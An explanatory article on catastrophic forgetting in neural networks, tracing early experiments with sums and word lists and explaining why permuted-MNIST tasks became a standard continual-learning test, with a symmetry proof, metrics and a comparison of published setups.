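# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks: what permuted-input tasks reveal and why they became a standard test

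## Forgetting in networks trained on one task after another

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when an artificial neural network trains on later ones. A network that has learned one task well may fail it almost completely after brief training on another. Older papers call the effect catastrophic interference. Psychologists first reported it in 1989 and 1990. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to keep learning new things without forgetting old ones.

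To study forgetting, researchers need a sequence of tasks, where each task is a dataset that the network learns before the next begins. They often create this sequence from a single dataset, usually the MNIST images of handwritten digits, by shuffling its input features into a new fixed order for each task. These permuted-input tasks came fairly late. The first experiments used sums and word lists, whose shortcomings largely explain why researchers later wanted a different kind of task.

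### Networks, gradient steps and MNIST

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their pattern of activity is the network's internal representation of an input.

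Training starts from random weights and a loss L, a number that grows with the gap between the network's answers and the correct ones. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, tells for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing the gradient layer by layer. Training repeats the step thousands of times, each time on another handful of examples. Only those examples enter the formula, so earlier ones are left out unless someone adds them back.

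MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a fully connected network receives it as a list of 784 brightness values. The network usually has ten output units, one per digit, and its answer is the digit whose unit is most active. Ordinary training on MNIST is interleaved, with the digits mixed in random order so that examples of each one recur throughout training. Catastrophic forgetting is a problem of sequential training, in which the network is trained on one task and then on the next, with no further examples of the first.

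### A forgotten answer in a network with two weights

The smallest useful example is a single linear unit with two weights. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. With weights (0.5, 0.5), it maps the input (1, 1) to 1, the correct output for the first task. The second task is to map (1, 0) to 0. The unit currently outputs 0.5 for this input, so training must correct the error.

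If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input. The second input is 0 in the new task, so the second weight doesn't change, and the first weight decreases until the error is gone. Training ends with the weights at (0, 0.5). The network now fits the new task exactly, but its output for (1, 1) has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

Weights of (0, 1) would have satisfied both tasks, so the unit had enough capacity for both. Interleaved training finds these weights. With a learning rate of 0.5 and steps alternating between the two examples, each round cuts the first weight by a quarter while the two weights continue to sum to 1. After ten rounds, they are roughly (0.03, 0.97). Sequential training missed this solution because it stopped at the first point that solved the second task, and the gradient of the second task carries no information about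 which of its many solutions also solves the first.

For a linear unit, a gradient step on an input x′ with error e changes the output for another input x by −η·e·(x·x′), where η is the learning rate and x·x′ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the dot product is zero, training on one input doesn't change the output for the other. In the example, the dot product of (1, 1) and (1, 0) is 1 because both inputs use the first weight. The effect is more complicated in networks with hidden layers, but the underlying cause of forgetting is still that different inputs use the same weights.

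### Sums and word lists

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the problem in 1989. They wanted to know whether connectionist networks, as people then called neural networks used as models of the mind, could learn in the order people do. They first tested simple arithmetic, using a network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. The network trained on the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it made no mistakes, and then on the 17 "twos" sums alone.

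French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of work, reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five passes through the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth pass. The decline began immediately. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, reported a score of 57% after one pass and 30% after two.

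Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network to test how general the result was. They placed each sum in only one set, leaving 16 problems in each, and averaged over five runs. Performance collapsed again, from 16 correct answers to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. Changing the number of hidden units to 13 or 25 made little difference.

The network had not completely forgotten the ones. After 40 passes through the twos it got only 12.5% of the ones right, but three passes of retraining on the ones raised that to 86.3%, and five to 97.5%. It also relearned the ones faster than it learned a new set, the threes. Psychologists call this savings, a measure that dates back to Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885. If you relearn something quickly, it had left a trace, even if you could not recall it. A network can therefore score zero on a test while its weights still hold useful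 information. French's review cautions that later work found cases where the forgetting was not this shallow.

Hetherington and Seidenberg's second objection was that the arithmetic experiment was unrealistic, because no child practices all the ones, then all the twos, and never sees a one again. They trained a network in five stages that gradually dropped lower numbers as they introduced higher ones. The network still answered 91% of the ones correctly 35 passes after it last practiced them. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a model of school, but it is a weaker defense of the network, because the remedy is to keep showing it the old problems for a good while.

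McCloskey and Cohen's other experiment allows a better comparison with people, because human data existed for it. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had subjects learn a list that paired nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives, which psychologists call the AB–AC design. The network version had input units for the syllable and others for the context, a pattern that marked which list the question was about. The context kept the two lists from contradicting each other, so a network trained on both together could get everything right.

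People forgot the first list gradually. According to McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, human subjects could still recall more than half of the first list when their learning of the second had levelled off. The network, by contrast, had lost practically the whole first list before it got a single item of the second right.

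### Ratcliff's recognition tests

Roger Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied forgetting in tasks where the subject sees items one after another and then has to tell them from new ones. He tested encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input as their output; a close match between the two counts as recognising the item. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones, which agrees with the results for sums and word lists. With further learning, their ability to tell old items from new ones either fell or fluctuated, whereas people improve with more study.

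The second failure comes from what an encoder learns. A network that has learned to copy enough patterns may end up copying any pattern, including those it was never trained on, and then everything looks familiar. Noel and Amanda Sharkey analysed this in 1995 as "catastrophic remembering", and French's review treats it as a problem that models of this kind had not solved. It matters for attempts to cure forgetting because a network can score perfectly on its old items while having lost the ability to distinguish them from new ones.

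Ratcliff tried several variations on his models, but Hetherington and Seidenberg noted at the time that none of them behaved like people. They also thought recognition experiments were an unusual case, since the strictly ordered trials, fast presentation and simple, unrelated items leave little chance to rehearse.

Some animals seem more prone to forgetting than the human subjects were. French's review describes an experiment in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They took as long to relearn the 40-second interval as they had taken to learn the 8-second one, with no sign that the first round of training helped. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. French interprets this as possible catastrophic forgetting in a living brain. The pattern does match that of the networks, in which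 mixing the tasks during training also prevents forgetting. However, this is only one interpretation of results from one kind of timing task.

### Stability, plasticity and overlap

The stability–plasticity dilemma underlies this forgetting. Plasticity is a network's ability to learn a new task, and stability is its ability to retain an old one. Any memory needs some of both. A look-up table is perfectly stable because each new entry goes into its own slot, but it has no answer for an input that is not in the table. A network that uses the same weights for all inputs can make sensible guesses about new ones, but new learning changes those weights and can make the network forget what it learned before.

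French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, claimed that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between the internal representations in a network's hidden layers. He measured the overlap between the representations of two inputs by taking the smaller of each hidden unit's two activations and averaging over the units. If four hidden units respond to one input with (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and to another with (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4, or 0.3. Patterns that use entirely different units have an overlap of zero.

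To test the claim, French changed the training to reduce overlap. After each forward pass, his algorithm raised the activation of the one or two most active hidden units, slightly lowered the others, and adjusted the incoming weights to match. This method, which he called activation sharpening, works because backpropagation makes only small changes to the outgoing weights of a nearly silent unit, so a new item that activates two units out of eight leaves most of the old weights nearly unchanged. A network with eight hidden units learned eleven associations and then a twelfth, and French counted the training cycles it needed to recover one of the first eleven. Standard training needed 330 cycles on average, compared with 81 when one unit was sharpened and 53 when two were. Sharpening four units gave almost no benefit (326 cycles), and the measured overlap followed roughly the same pattern.

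This is decent evidence for the mechanism, though the network was tiny and the measure was relearning time, so it still needed some retraining on the old material. French also expected sharpening to somewhat reduce the network's ability to generalise, but did not measure by how much. McClelland and colleagues stressed this problem. A network can apply what it has learned about robins to sparrows only if their representations overlap, so removing the overlap removes much of the reason for using a network.

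They instead kept the overlap and changed the order of the examples. They took a network that had learned facts about plants and animals and taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they showed it only the penguin facts, it learned them quickly, but it also began to treat all the animals, and to a lesser extent the plants, as things that swim and cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old material, the network learned much more slowly but lost very little of its old knowledge. Learning in small steps let it find weights that suited both penguins and other birds.

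McClelland and colleagues proposed that this is why the brain divides learning between the hippocampus and the neocortex. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores a new experience quickly. Later, during rest and sleep, it repeatedly reactivates the memory, and each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the neocortex, in among everything else the neocortex is processing. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus erases recent memories but spares remote ones. Recordings from rats supported part of this account. Groups of 50 to 100 hippocampal cells that had fired together while the animal explored a place fired together again in the sleep that followed, but had not done so in the sleep before. McClelland and colleagues conceded that there was little direct evidence of the same patterns returning in the neocortex.

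In machine learning this idea is called replay, which means mixing stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training. Researchers in the 1990s called it rehearsal, and every version they tried reduced forgetting, but it required keeping the old examples. In 1995 Anthony Robins avoided this requirement with pseudorehearsal, which feeds random inputs to the trained network, records its outputs, and mixes these made-up pairs, or pseudopatterns, with the new material. The pairs approximately preserve what the network used to compute, but they work less well than real examples. Other researchers followed French in using sparser representations, in which few units are active at once. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington reported that pretraining on a random sample from a well-structured domain eliminated the interference. French and, independently, Bernard Ans and Stéphane Rousset built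 pairs of networks, one for new learning and one for storage, that exchanged pseudopatterns.

### What the early tests could not measure

It was hard to say which of these remedies was best, or how any of them would hold up over a long sequence of tasks, because the arithmetic problems came in only a handful of sets and the sets were not interchangeable. McCloskey and Cohen's network coded each digit with three neighbouring input units, so that digits one apart shared two units and digits more than two apart shared none. Switching from the ones to the twos was therefore a different kind of change from switching from the ones to the sevens. Even for the savings result, Hetherington and Seidenberg had to train a fresh network on the ones and threes together to check that one set was not simply easier than the other. This settled the question for two sets, but a sequence of fifty would have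 needed many such checks, and there may not have been fifty sets of sums to use.

Word lists avoid that problem because an experimenter can make up any number of arbitrary pairs. But arbitrary pairs have no structure that a network could generalise, so there is no point in testing it on examples it has not seen. The researchers who revived the subject in 2013, with much larger networks, needed to be able to create as many tasks as they wanted, each with structure to learn and all equally hard by construction.

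## How permuting the inputs makes a series of equally hard tasks

Permuting the inputs of a single dataset produces as many equally hard tasks as anyone wants. The shuffled MNIST images look like noise to a person, but each version is exactly as hard for a fully connected network to learn as the original. A short algebraic argument proves this and shows when it no longer holds.

### The procedure

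Each task in permuted MNIST goes through the same steps:

1. Draw a random order of the 784 pixel positions.
2. Rearrange every training image and every test image in that order.
3. Keep the labels, so that a shuffled 7 still counts as a 7.
4. Train the network on the shuffled training images, then test it on this task and on all the earlier ones.
5. Draw a new order and start again, with the weights as the last task left them.

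The order has to stay fixed within a task. If every image had its own random order, a network could learn only how many pixels of each brightness an image has. The test images need the same order as the training images, as Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) state in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. The supply of tasks is practically endless, because 784 pixels have 784! possible orders, a number with more than 1,900 digits. On average, a random order leaves only one pixel in its original place.

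The procedure does not require images. Kemker and colleagues also permuted lists of features that other networks had extracted from bird photographs and sound clips. With images, some researchers shuffle only a central square, which makes the tasks more alike.

Shuffling an image's pixels can change the weighted sums a network computes from them, as a four-pixel example shows. Suppose the pixels, reading the top row first, have the brightness values (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0), and the random order is (3, 1, 4, 2). The third pixel moves to the first place, the first pixel to the second, and so on, giving (0.7, 0.9, 0, 0.2). If a hidden unit has learned the weights (1, −1, 2, 0.5) on the original images, its weighted sum is 0.9 − 0.2 + 1.4 + 0 = 2.1 for the original image and 0.7 − 0.9 + 0 + 0.1 = −0.1 for the shuffled one, although both contain the same four numbers.

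Shuffling the weights in the same way restores the original sum. With the weights (2, 1, 0.5, −1), the sum for the shuffled image is 1.4 + 0.9 + 0 − 0.2 = 2.1.

### Why the tasks are equally hard

The repair works for any order and any number of hidden units. Write the image as a column x of 784 numbers, and the first layer's weights as a matrix W with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each pixel. The hidden units then receive Wx, plus their biases. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying x by it gives the shuffled image Px. Its transpose Pᵀ puts the pixels back, so PᵀP is the identity matrix, and

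(WPᵀ)(Px) = W(PᵀP)x = Wx.

The matrix WPᵀ is W with its columns in the new order. A network with first layer WPᵀ and all other layers unchanged gives each shuffled image the same answer that the original network gives the original image. Every solution to one task therefore corresponds to a solution to the other, with the same loss and test accuracy. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) uses the linear version of this argument to show that if a linear model can fit one task perfectly, it can also fit the transformed task perfectly.

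The existence of a twin does not yet prove that training will find it as easily. For that, consider one gradient step. In the first layer, a step on image x subtracts ηδxᵀ from W, where η is the learning rate and δ lists how fast the loss rises with the input to each hidden unit. The twin's hidden units receive the same inputs, so it has the same δ, and its biases and later layers change in the same way. Its first layer becomes

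WPᵀ − ηδ(Px)ᵀ = (W − ηδxᵀ)Pᵀ,

which is the twin of the updated original. Two networks that start as twins, and train on the same images in the same sequence, stay twins to the end.

In practice, each network starts from its own random weights, usually independent and identically distributed, meaning each weight is a separate draw from the same distribution. Goldfarb and colleagues, for example, drew each first-layer weight uniformly from between −1/√784 and 1/√784, or about ±0.036. Reordering the columns of the first-layer weight matrix W then produces an equally likely matrix. Training from scratch therefore has the same distribution of outcomes on every permuted task, including the same average accuracy, spread between runs and typical number of steps. Individual runs will differ a little, as they would on the same task.

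Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved a general form of this result. Their theorem has three conditions: each network must have a twin, twins must still be twins after each training step, and both twins must be equally likely as random starting points. The last condition depends only on the first layer's starting weights. The theorem also covers Adam and AdaGrad, which use a weight's past gradients to set the size of its next step. With these optimisers, the permuted tasks are still equally hard if the first layer's starting weights are independent and identically distributed. This matters for the benchmark because few researchers train with plain gradient descent alone. Plain gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights has a stronger symmetry, which also covers rotations of the input.

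Results are easier to interpret when tasks are equally hard. If the tasks differ in difficulty, a high final error may mean severe forgetting or merely a few hard tasks. In *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2019), Nguyen, Achille and colleagues estimated the complexity of each task in a sequence and added up the estimates. For some of the leading methods against forgetting, the final error rate rose strongly with this total. To study the effect of differences between successive tasks separately, Nguyen and colleagues proposed comparing different orderings of the same tasks, which holds the total fixed. With permuted tasks and a fully connected network, the total depends only on the number of tasks.

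### After the first task

The proof applies to a newly initialized network. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes each permuted task as equal in difficulty to the original MNIST problem, which is right for a network that learns the task from scratch. In a sequence, the network learns only the first task from scratch. By the second, the columns of W are no longer interchangeable, because those for central pixels have adapted to the strokes of the digits, while those for pixels that are black in every image have received no gradient and still have their starting values.

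After a network has trained on the first task, learning the second is equivalent to relearning the first with the trained columns of the first layer shuffled. This could be a better starting point than a fresh network, since the later layers are already partly trained to tell digits apart. It could also be worse, and we can't tell which from the algebra alone. So if a network reaches 97% on its first task and 95% on its tenth, we can't attribute the drop to a harder task, but the network's ability to learn may well have changed.

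The whole sequence has a weaker symmetry. Applying the same extra shuffle to the images of every task only relabels the input units, so a newly initialized fully connected network will have the same distribution of results as before. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018) describes a version in which the first task is ordinary MNIST and each later task has a fresh permutation, whereas *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a permutation for every task. Because of the symmetry, this difference does not affect a fully connected network's results on average.

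The tasks are also equally related to one another on average. If the second task uses P₁ and the fifth uses P₂, the shuffle that turns the second into the fifth is P₂P₁ᵀ, which is also uniformly random, so one pair of tasks is closer than another only by chance. McCloskey and Cohen's sums lacked this property because the ones and the twos shared input units that the ones and the sevens did not. With permuted tasks, if a network forgets its second task more than its fifth over many runs, the cause must be their place in the sequence.

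### What the tasks share

Kemker and colleagues call permuted tasks "overlapping" because each contains the same information and the same categories. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, call the input distributions of such tasks "unrelated". Both descriptions are reasonable, since they refer to different properties of the tasks.

The tasks share their information because a shuffle is reversible. Anyone who knows the order can recover the original image exactly. They also share their classes. As *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) notes, every permuted task involves all ten digits, whereas each task in split MNIST has different ones. In the usual version, the tasks also share the output units, so that the unit for 7 must respond to the shuffled 7s of every task. (Researchers can instead give each task its own output units, or ask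 the network to work out which task an image came from.)

The meaning of each input changes from task to task. An input unit that received a pixel from the middle of the image in the first task might receive one from a corner in the second and one from a digit's lower edge in the third. The weights from that unit that are useful for one task are therefore mostly useless for the others. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* points out that networks may struggle to use what they learned on earlier tasks for this reason. Its experiments also permute the labels, to remove most of what the shared outputs might carry over. Every second task repeats the first permutation, and permuting the labels helps to isolate the benefit of returning to an earlier task.

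Permuted tasks can interfere with one another because they give different meanings to the same input units. Shuffling the pixels reduces the interference between images but does not remove it. The average MNIST pixel has about 13% of full brightness, so on a scale from 0 to 1, the dot product of two images from different permuted tasks averages about 784 × 0.13², or 13, compared with roughly 88 for an image with itself. In a single linear unit, that is enough for a training step on one image to change the output for the other.

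The tasks also don't contradict each other, whereas Barnes and Underwood's word lists would have without a context signal. Permuted tasks could conflict on a very small image, since shuffling four pixels can turn a vertical bar into a horizontal one. But with 784 pixels, the chance that a shuffled 3 matches some 8 from another task is negligible. A single network with shared outputs can therefore solve all the tasks at once without a context signal, if it has enough weights.

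Even quite a small network can learn ten permuted tasks at once. In *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019), a network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached 97% accuracy when it trained on all ten together. This shows that, as in the two-weight example, weights that suit every task exist and mixed training finds them. The same network, trained by the same method, reached 93% when it learned the tasks one after another and stored no old examples. That method was designed to limit forgetting, so the four-point gap is a poor guide to how much a network forgets in ordinary training.

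### Where the proof breaks

A convolutional network, the standard design for images before about 2020, relies on the arrangement of its input pixels. Its first layer looks at small patches, such as squares of five by five pixels, and applies the same few weights to every patch. This works well because neighbouring pixels in a photograph or drawing are related and a stroke looks much the same wherever it appears. Shuffling the pixels scatters neighbours across the image. The twin network's weight matrix WPᵀ still exists, but it would have to connect each unit to pixels all over the image, so it is no longer a convolution and a convolutional first layer cannot represent it.

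Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured how much harder shuffling the pixels makes the task. They started a network from random weights and let training change them only along a limited number of random directions, then increased that number until the network reached 90% of its normal accuracy. A fully connected network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 directions on MNIST, whether or not the pixels were shuffled. A convolutional network needed only 290 on ordinary MNIST but 1,400 on the shuffled version, more than the fully connected network. These figures come from single runs, but the gap between 290 and 1,400 is far too large to be noise.

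Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, found the same weakness by counting errors during training. They trained a network with two convolutional layers on one dataset at a time and checked each training image each time it came up. They counted a forgetting event when the network classified an image correctly at one showing and incorrectly at the next. They called an image "unforgettable" if the network learned it at some point and never got it wrong again.

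On ordinary MNIST, 55,012 of the 60,000 training images (91.7%) were unforgettable in all five runs. On a permuted version, only 45,181 (75.3%) were, so the remaining share tripled, from about 8% to about 25%. Toneva and colleagues also removed training images, starting with those the network forgot least often. They could remove 80% of the ordinary images without hurting test performance, but only 50% of the permuted ones. They attribute the difference to the loss of local patterns such as the horizontal bar of a 7.

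The counts measure forgetting within a single task, with all ten digits mixed together, so they do not directly measure how much a network loses when it moves from one permutation to another. They do show that a permuted task is harder than the original for a convolutional network. The experiment had no fully connected network for comparison, but Li, Farkhoor and colleagues provide one. If a convolutional network's first task is ordinary MNIST, the sequence therefore starts with one easy task and continues with harder ones, an inequality that permuting was supposed to remove.

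The symmetry is a disadvantage for fully connected networks too. A network that learns equally well under any shuffle has no built-in preference for the arrangement of real images. Li, Zhang and Arora quantified this disadvantage using a task where the label says whether the first half of the inputs has a larger sum of squares than the second half. They proved that, for inputs of length d, fully connected networks with the rotation symmetry need a number of training examples that grows at least as fast as d², while a suitable convolutional network needs only a fixed number, whatever the length. Permuted tasks are equally hard for a fully connected network because it ignores the image layout in all of them, including the unshuffled one.

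### Measuring what the network loses

After each task, a researcher tests the network on all the tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato arrange the results in a matrix R, where the entry Rᵢ,ⱼ is the test accuracy on task j after the network has finished training on task i. Reading down a column shows how the network's accuracy on one task changes as it learns others. Here is an invented example with three permuted tasks, in percent:

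| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 97 | 10 | 10 |
| After training on task 2 | 88 | 97 | 10 |
| After training on task 3 | 70 | 86 | 97 |

The diagonal shows the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it. The entries above the diagonal are for tasks the network has not yet learned, and they are near 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten digits.

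Two numbers sum up the matrix. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row. For T tasks,

ACC = (1/T) Σ R_T,ᵢ, summed over i = 1 to T,

which in the example is (70 + 86 + 97)/3, or 84.3%. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy since the network first learned each task, leaving out the last task, which has had no time to change:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (R_T,ᵢ − Rᵢ,ᵢ), summed over i = 1 to T − 1.

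Accuracy fell by 27 points on the first task and 11 on the second, so backward transfer is (−27 − 11)/2, or −19 points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato equate a large negative value with catastrophic forgetting. A positive value would mean that training on later tasks had improved performance on earlier ones.

Neither average accuracy nor backward transfer is enough to judge a method on its own. Average accuracy includes the task the network has just learned, which inflates the score most when the sequence is short. After two tasks, a network that has fallen to guessing on the first still averages about 53%. Backward transfer doesn't penalize a network for failing to learn new tasks. A network that learned the first of three tasks and then froze would finish with accuracies of 97%, 10% and 10%. Its backward transfer would be zero, indicating no forgetting, because it kept the first task and had learned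 nothing else to lose, but its average accuracy would be only 39%. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest preferring the method with the higher backward transfer when two methods have similar average accuracy. This puts average accuracy first, which seems the right order.

They also define forward transfer, the average accuracy on each task just before the network trains on it, minus the accuracy of an untrained network. In the example it is zero. It should be close to zero on any fully permuted sequence with fresh random orders, since no network can predict an order it hasn't seen. Earlier training could still help the network learn a new task faster, but forward transfer in this sense doesn't measure that.

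### Choices that change the numbers

"Permuted MNIST" fixes the images and the shuffling but very little else. The published set-ups differ in almost every other respect:

| Source | Units per hidden layer | Tasks | Training on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | 100 | 20 | 1 pass over 1,000 images |
| Kirkpatrick and colleagues (training curves) | 400 | 3 | 20 passes |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | 400 or 20 | up to 4 | 100 passes |
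| *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* | 100 | 10 | 800 passes |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato processed ten images at a time, so their networks took 100 gradient steps on each task. Goldfarb and colleagues processed 64 at a time, or roughly 94,000 steps per task on the full training set. A network may not have finished learning a task after 100 steps, while 94,000 steps give it ample time to overwrite the previous one. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) falls in between, with ten passes through the data. Its networks have two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

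Wider networks score much higher. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* collected published results for ten permuted tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks, scored 97% with two hidden layers of 2,000 units and 84% with two layers of 100. Synaptic intelligence, a related method, scored 97% and 86%. The results for small and large networks came from different teams, so tuning may explain part of the gap. But the paper's own method also improved, from 93% to 95.5%, when its first hidden layer grew from 100 units to 250. The paper concludes that permuted MNIST mainly tests a network's capacity, and that scores from networks of different sizes or sequences of different lengths are not comparable. It recommends layers of 100 or 256 units and at least ten tasks, which makes the test harder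 but does not specify the amount of training.

Permuted-input tests also differ in image size. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) adds a blank border to the MNIST images, enlarging them to 32 by 32 pixels, and then permutes all 1,024 positions. In each task, 240 of those positions are blank in every image. A weight from an input that is always zero has a gradient of zero, so ordinary training on a task leaves the weights from these positions, nearly a quarter of the first layer's weights, unchanged. The same is true of weights from pixels that were already black in every MNIST image. The additional unchanged weights from the border should make forgetting slightly milder than in the 784-pixel version.

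Experiments can also use images from old tasks to decide when to stop training, without training the network on them. To give their comparison method the best chance, Kirkpatrick and colleagues stopped its training on a task when the error rose on held-out images from all the permutations so far, then restored the best weights. Kemker and colleagues allowed held-out images from the current task only, so that no method had an advantage over the others.

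The last choice is whether to reset the optimiser's running averages when the task changes. Adam keeps averages of each weight's past gradients, and at the start of a new task these still come from the old permutation. If they aren't reset to zero, the first steps on the new task partly follow the old task's gradients, with step sizes that suited the old arrangement of pixels. Goldfarb and colleagues used plain gradient descent without momentum, which keeps no averages to reset.

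## From one pair of permutations to a standard test

Permuted MNIST began as a comparison of two tasks. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013), Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on digits with the pixels in one random order, then on the same digits in another order. Papers that credit them with the benchmark now use ten, a hundred or even five hundred permutations. Researchers began using these longer sequences in 2016 to test methods that protect a network's old weights.

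### Learning Italian after Spanish

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a network learns a familiar problem in an unfamiliar format. Their example is a Spanish speaker learning Italian. The two languages have similar grammar, so the learner already has the concept of the second person of "to be" and only has to link the Italian "sei" to it, alongside the Spanish "eres". Learning Italian could damage the learner's Spanish in two ways. The shared concept might change, for instance if neurons used for verb conjugation became used for something else. Or the concept might survive but lose its link to "eres".

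The permuted pair is a small version of this problem. The digits in both tasks consist of pen strokes, so a network that has learned to combine strokes into digits could keep that ability and learn only which pixels now make up each stroke.

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that forgetting depends on how the old and new tasks are related, so they added two other pairs of tasks. In the "similar" pair, the network classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, first for one product category and then for another. The "dissimilar" pair combined Amazon reviews with MNIST. To match these two tasks, they kept only two of the ten digits and compressed the reviews from 5,000 features to the size of an MNIST image.

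They also pointed out that some models cannot retain anything from an earlier task. If a model's loss has a single minimum, as with a support vector machine (a classifier popular before deep learning), training on the second task always ends at the same weights, regardless of the first task. A neural network can retain something because many different settings of its weights solve the same task.

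### Two hundred networks for each pair

The experiment compared eight methods, pairing each of two training algorithms with each of four activation functions (the nonlinear functions that units apply to their weighted sums). The sigmoid squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and the rectifier replaces negative sums with zero. The other two work on groups of units. Maxout passes on only the largest sum in each group, while local winner-take-all (LWTA) keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero.

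The two training algorithms were stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes gradient steps on small batches of examples, and SGD with dropout, a recent technique at the time. Each time an example comes up, dropout switches off a random selection of units, here about half of the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained each method with 25 random combinations of settings, such as layer sizes, starting weights and learning-rate schedule, for a total of 200 networks per pair of tasks. They chose the settings at random because researchers who tune by hand may do a better job on the methods they know or hope will do best.

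Each network trained on the old task until its error on held-out examples had not improved for 100 passes through the data. It then started the new task from the weights that had given the lowest error. Training on the new task ended when the error on held-out examples from both tasks together had not improved for 100 passes.

After every pass through the new task, they plotted the test error on both tasks as a point on a graph. The trade-off curve for a method joins the best points from its 25 networks, so it shows the lowest error on the new task for each level of error on the old one. If one network reached 3% on the old task and 5% on the new, and another reached 6% and 2%, both points could lie on the curve. A point at 7% and 5% would be left off, because the other two have lower error on the old task and no higher error on the new one.

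These curves show what a method can achieve with the best settings and the best stopping point, and finding that point takes data from the old task. A network that trains on the new task until it has finished learning may forget much more.

### What dropout and the first layer did

Networks trained with dropout did better than those trained with plain SGD, with all four activation functions and on all three task pairs. They were better at learning the new task, at retaining the old one, and across most of the trade-offs between the two.

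Dropout may help partly because it makes larger networks usable. Without it, the usual way to stop a network from memorising its training examples was to keep it small, perhaps barely large enough for the first task. On ordinary MNIST, the best rectifier network with dropout had 56% more weights than the best one without it. But on the dissimilar pair, dropout improved performance even though the best networks were mostly smaller with it, so size can't be the whole explanation, and Goodfellow and colleagues offered no other.

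The ranking of activation functions changed from one task pair to the next. The sigmoid was the worst under some conditions and the best under others. Only maxout with dropout appeared on the overall frontier for all three pairs. A ranking based on the permuted pair alone would not have held for the reviews.

The answer to the question about Spanish and Italian was mostly no. The networks learned both permuted tasks, but apparently not by attaching new pixels to old concepts. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the best network's first-layer weights as pictures and saw no noticeable change in what the weights seemed to detect. (They wrote that they compared the end of the old task with the beginning of the new one, when the weights would be identical, but they presumably meant the end of the new one.) They inferred that the higher layers had changed to cope with "a relatively arbitrary projection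 of the input".

This could work because a first layer with hundreds of units passes on a lot of information about a shuffled image, even if its stroke detectors no longer detect strokes, and later layers can learn to use that information. But the evidence is thin. It comes from looking at pictures of one network's weights, without measuring how much any of them had changed. Later measurements of which weights each task relies on also suggest that the upper layers are the ones networks share between tasks.

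### Which paper introduced the permuted tasks

Later papers disagree about who used permuted tasks first. Kirkpatrick and colleagues credit two 2013 papers, *Compete to Compute* and one by Goodfellow and colleagues. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task* (Serrà, Surís and colleagues, 2018) credits only *Compete to Compute*.

In *Compete to Compute*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues divided MNIST by digit and left the pixels in their usual places, so the paper contains no sequence of permuted tasks. Their networks learned 0 to 4 first and then 5 to 9. Before the second task, the researchers stored the output layer and replaced it with a new one. They put the old layer back to test the network on 0 to 4. This setup is now called split MNIST, here with two tasks and a separate output head for each.

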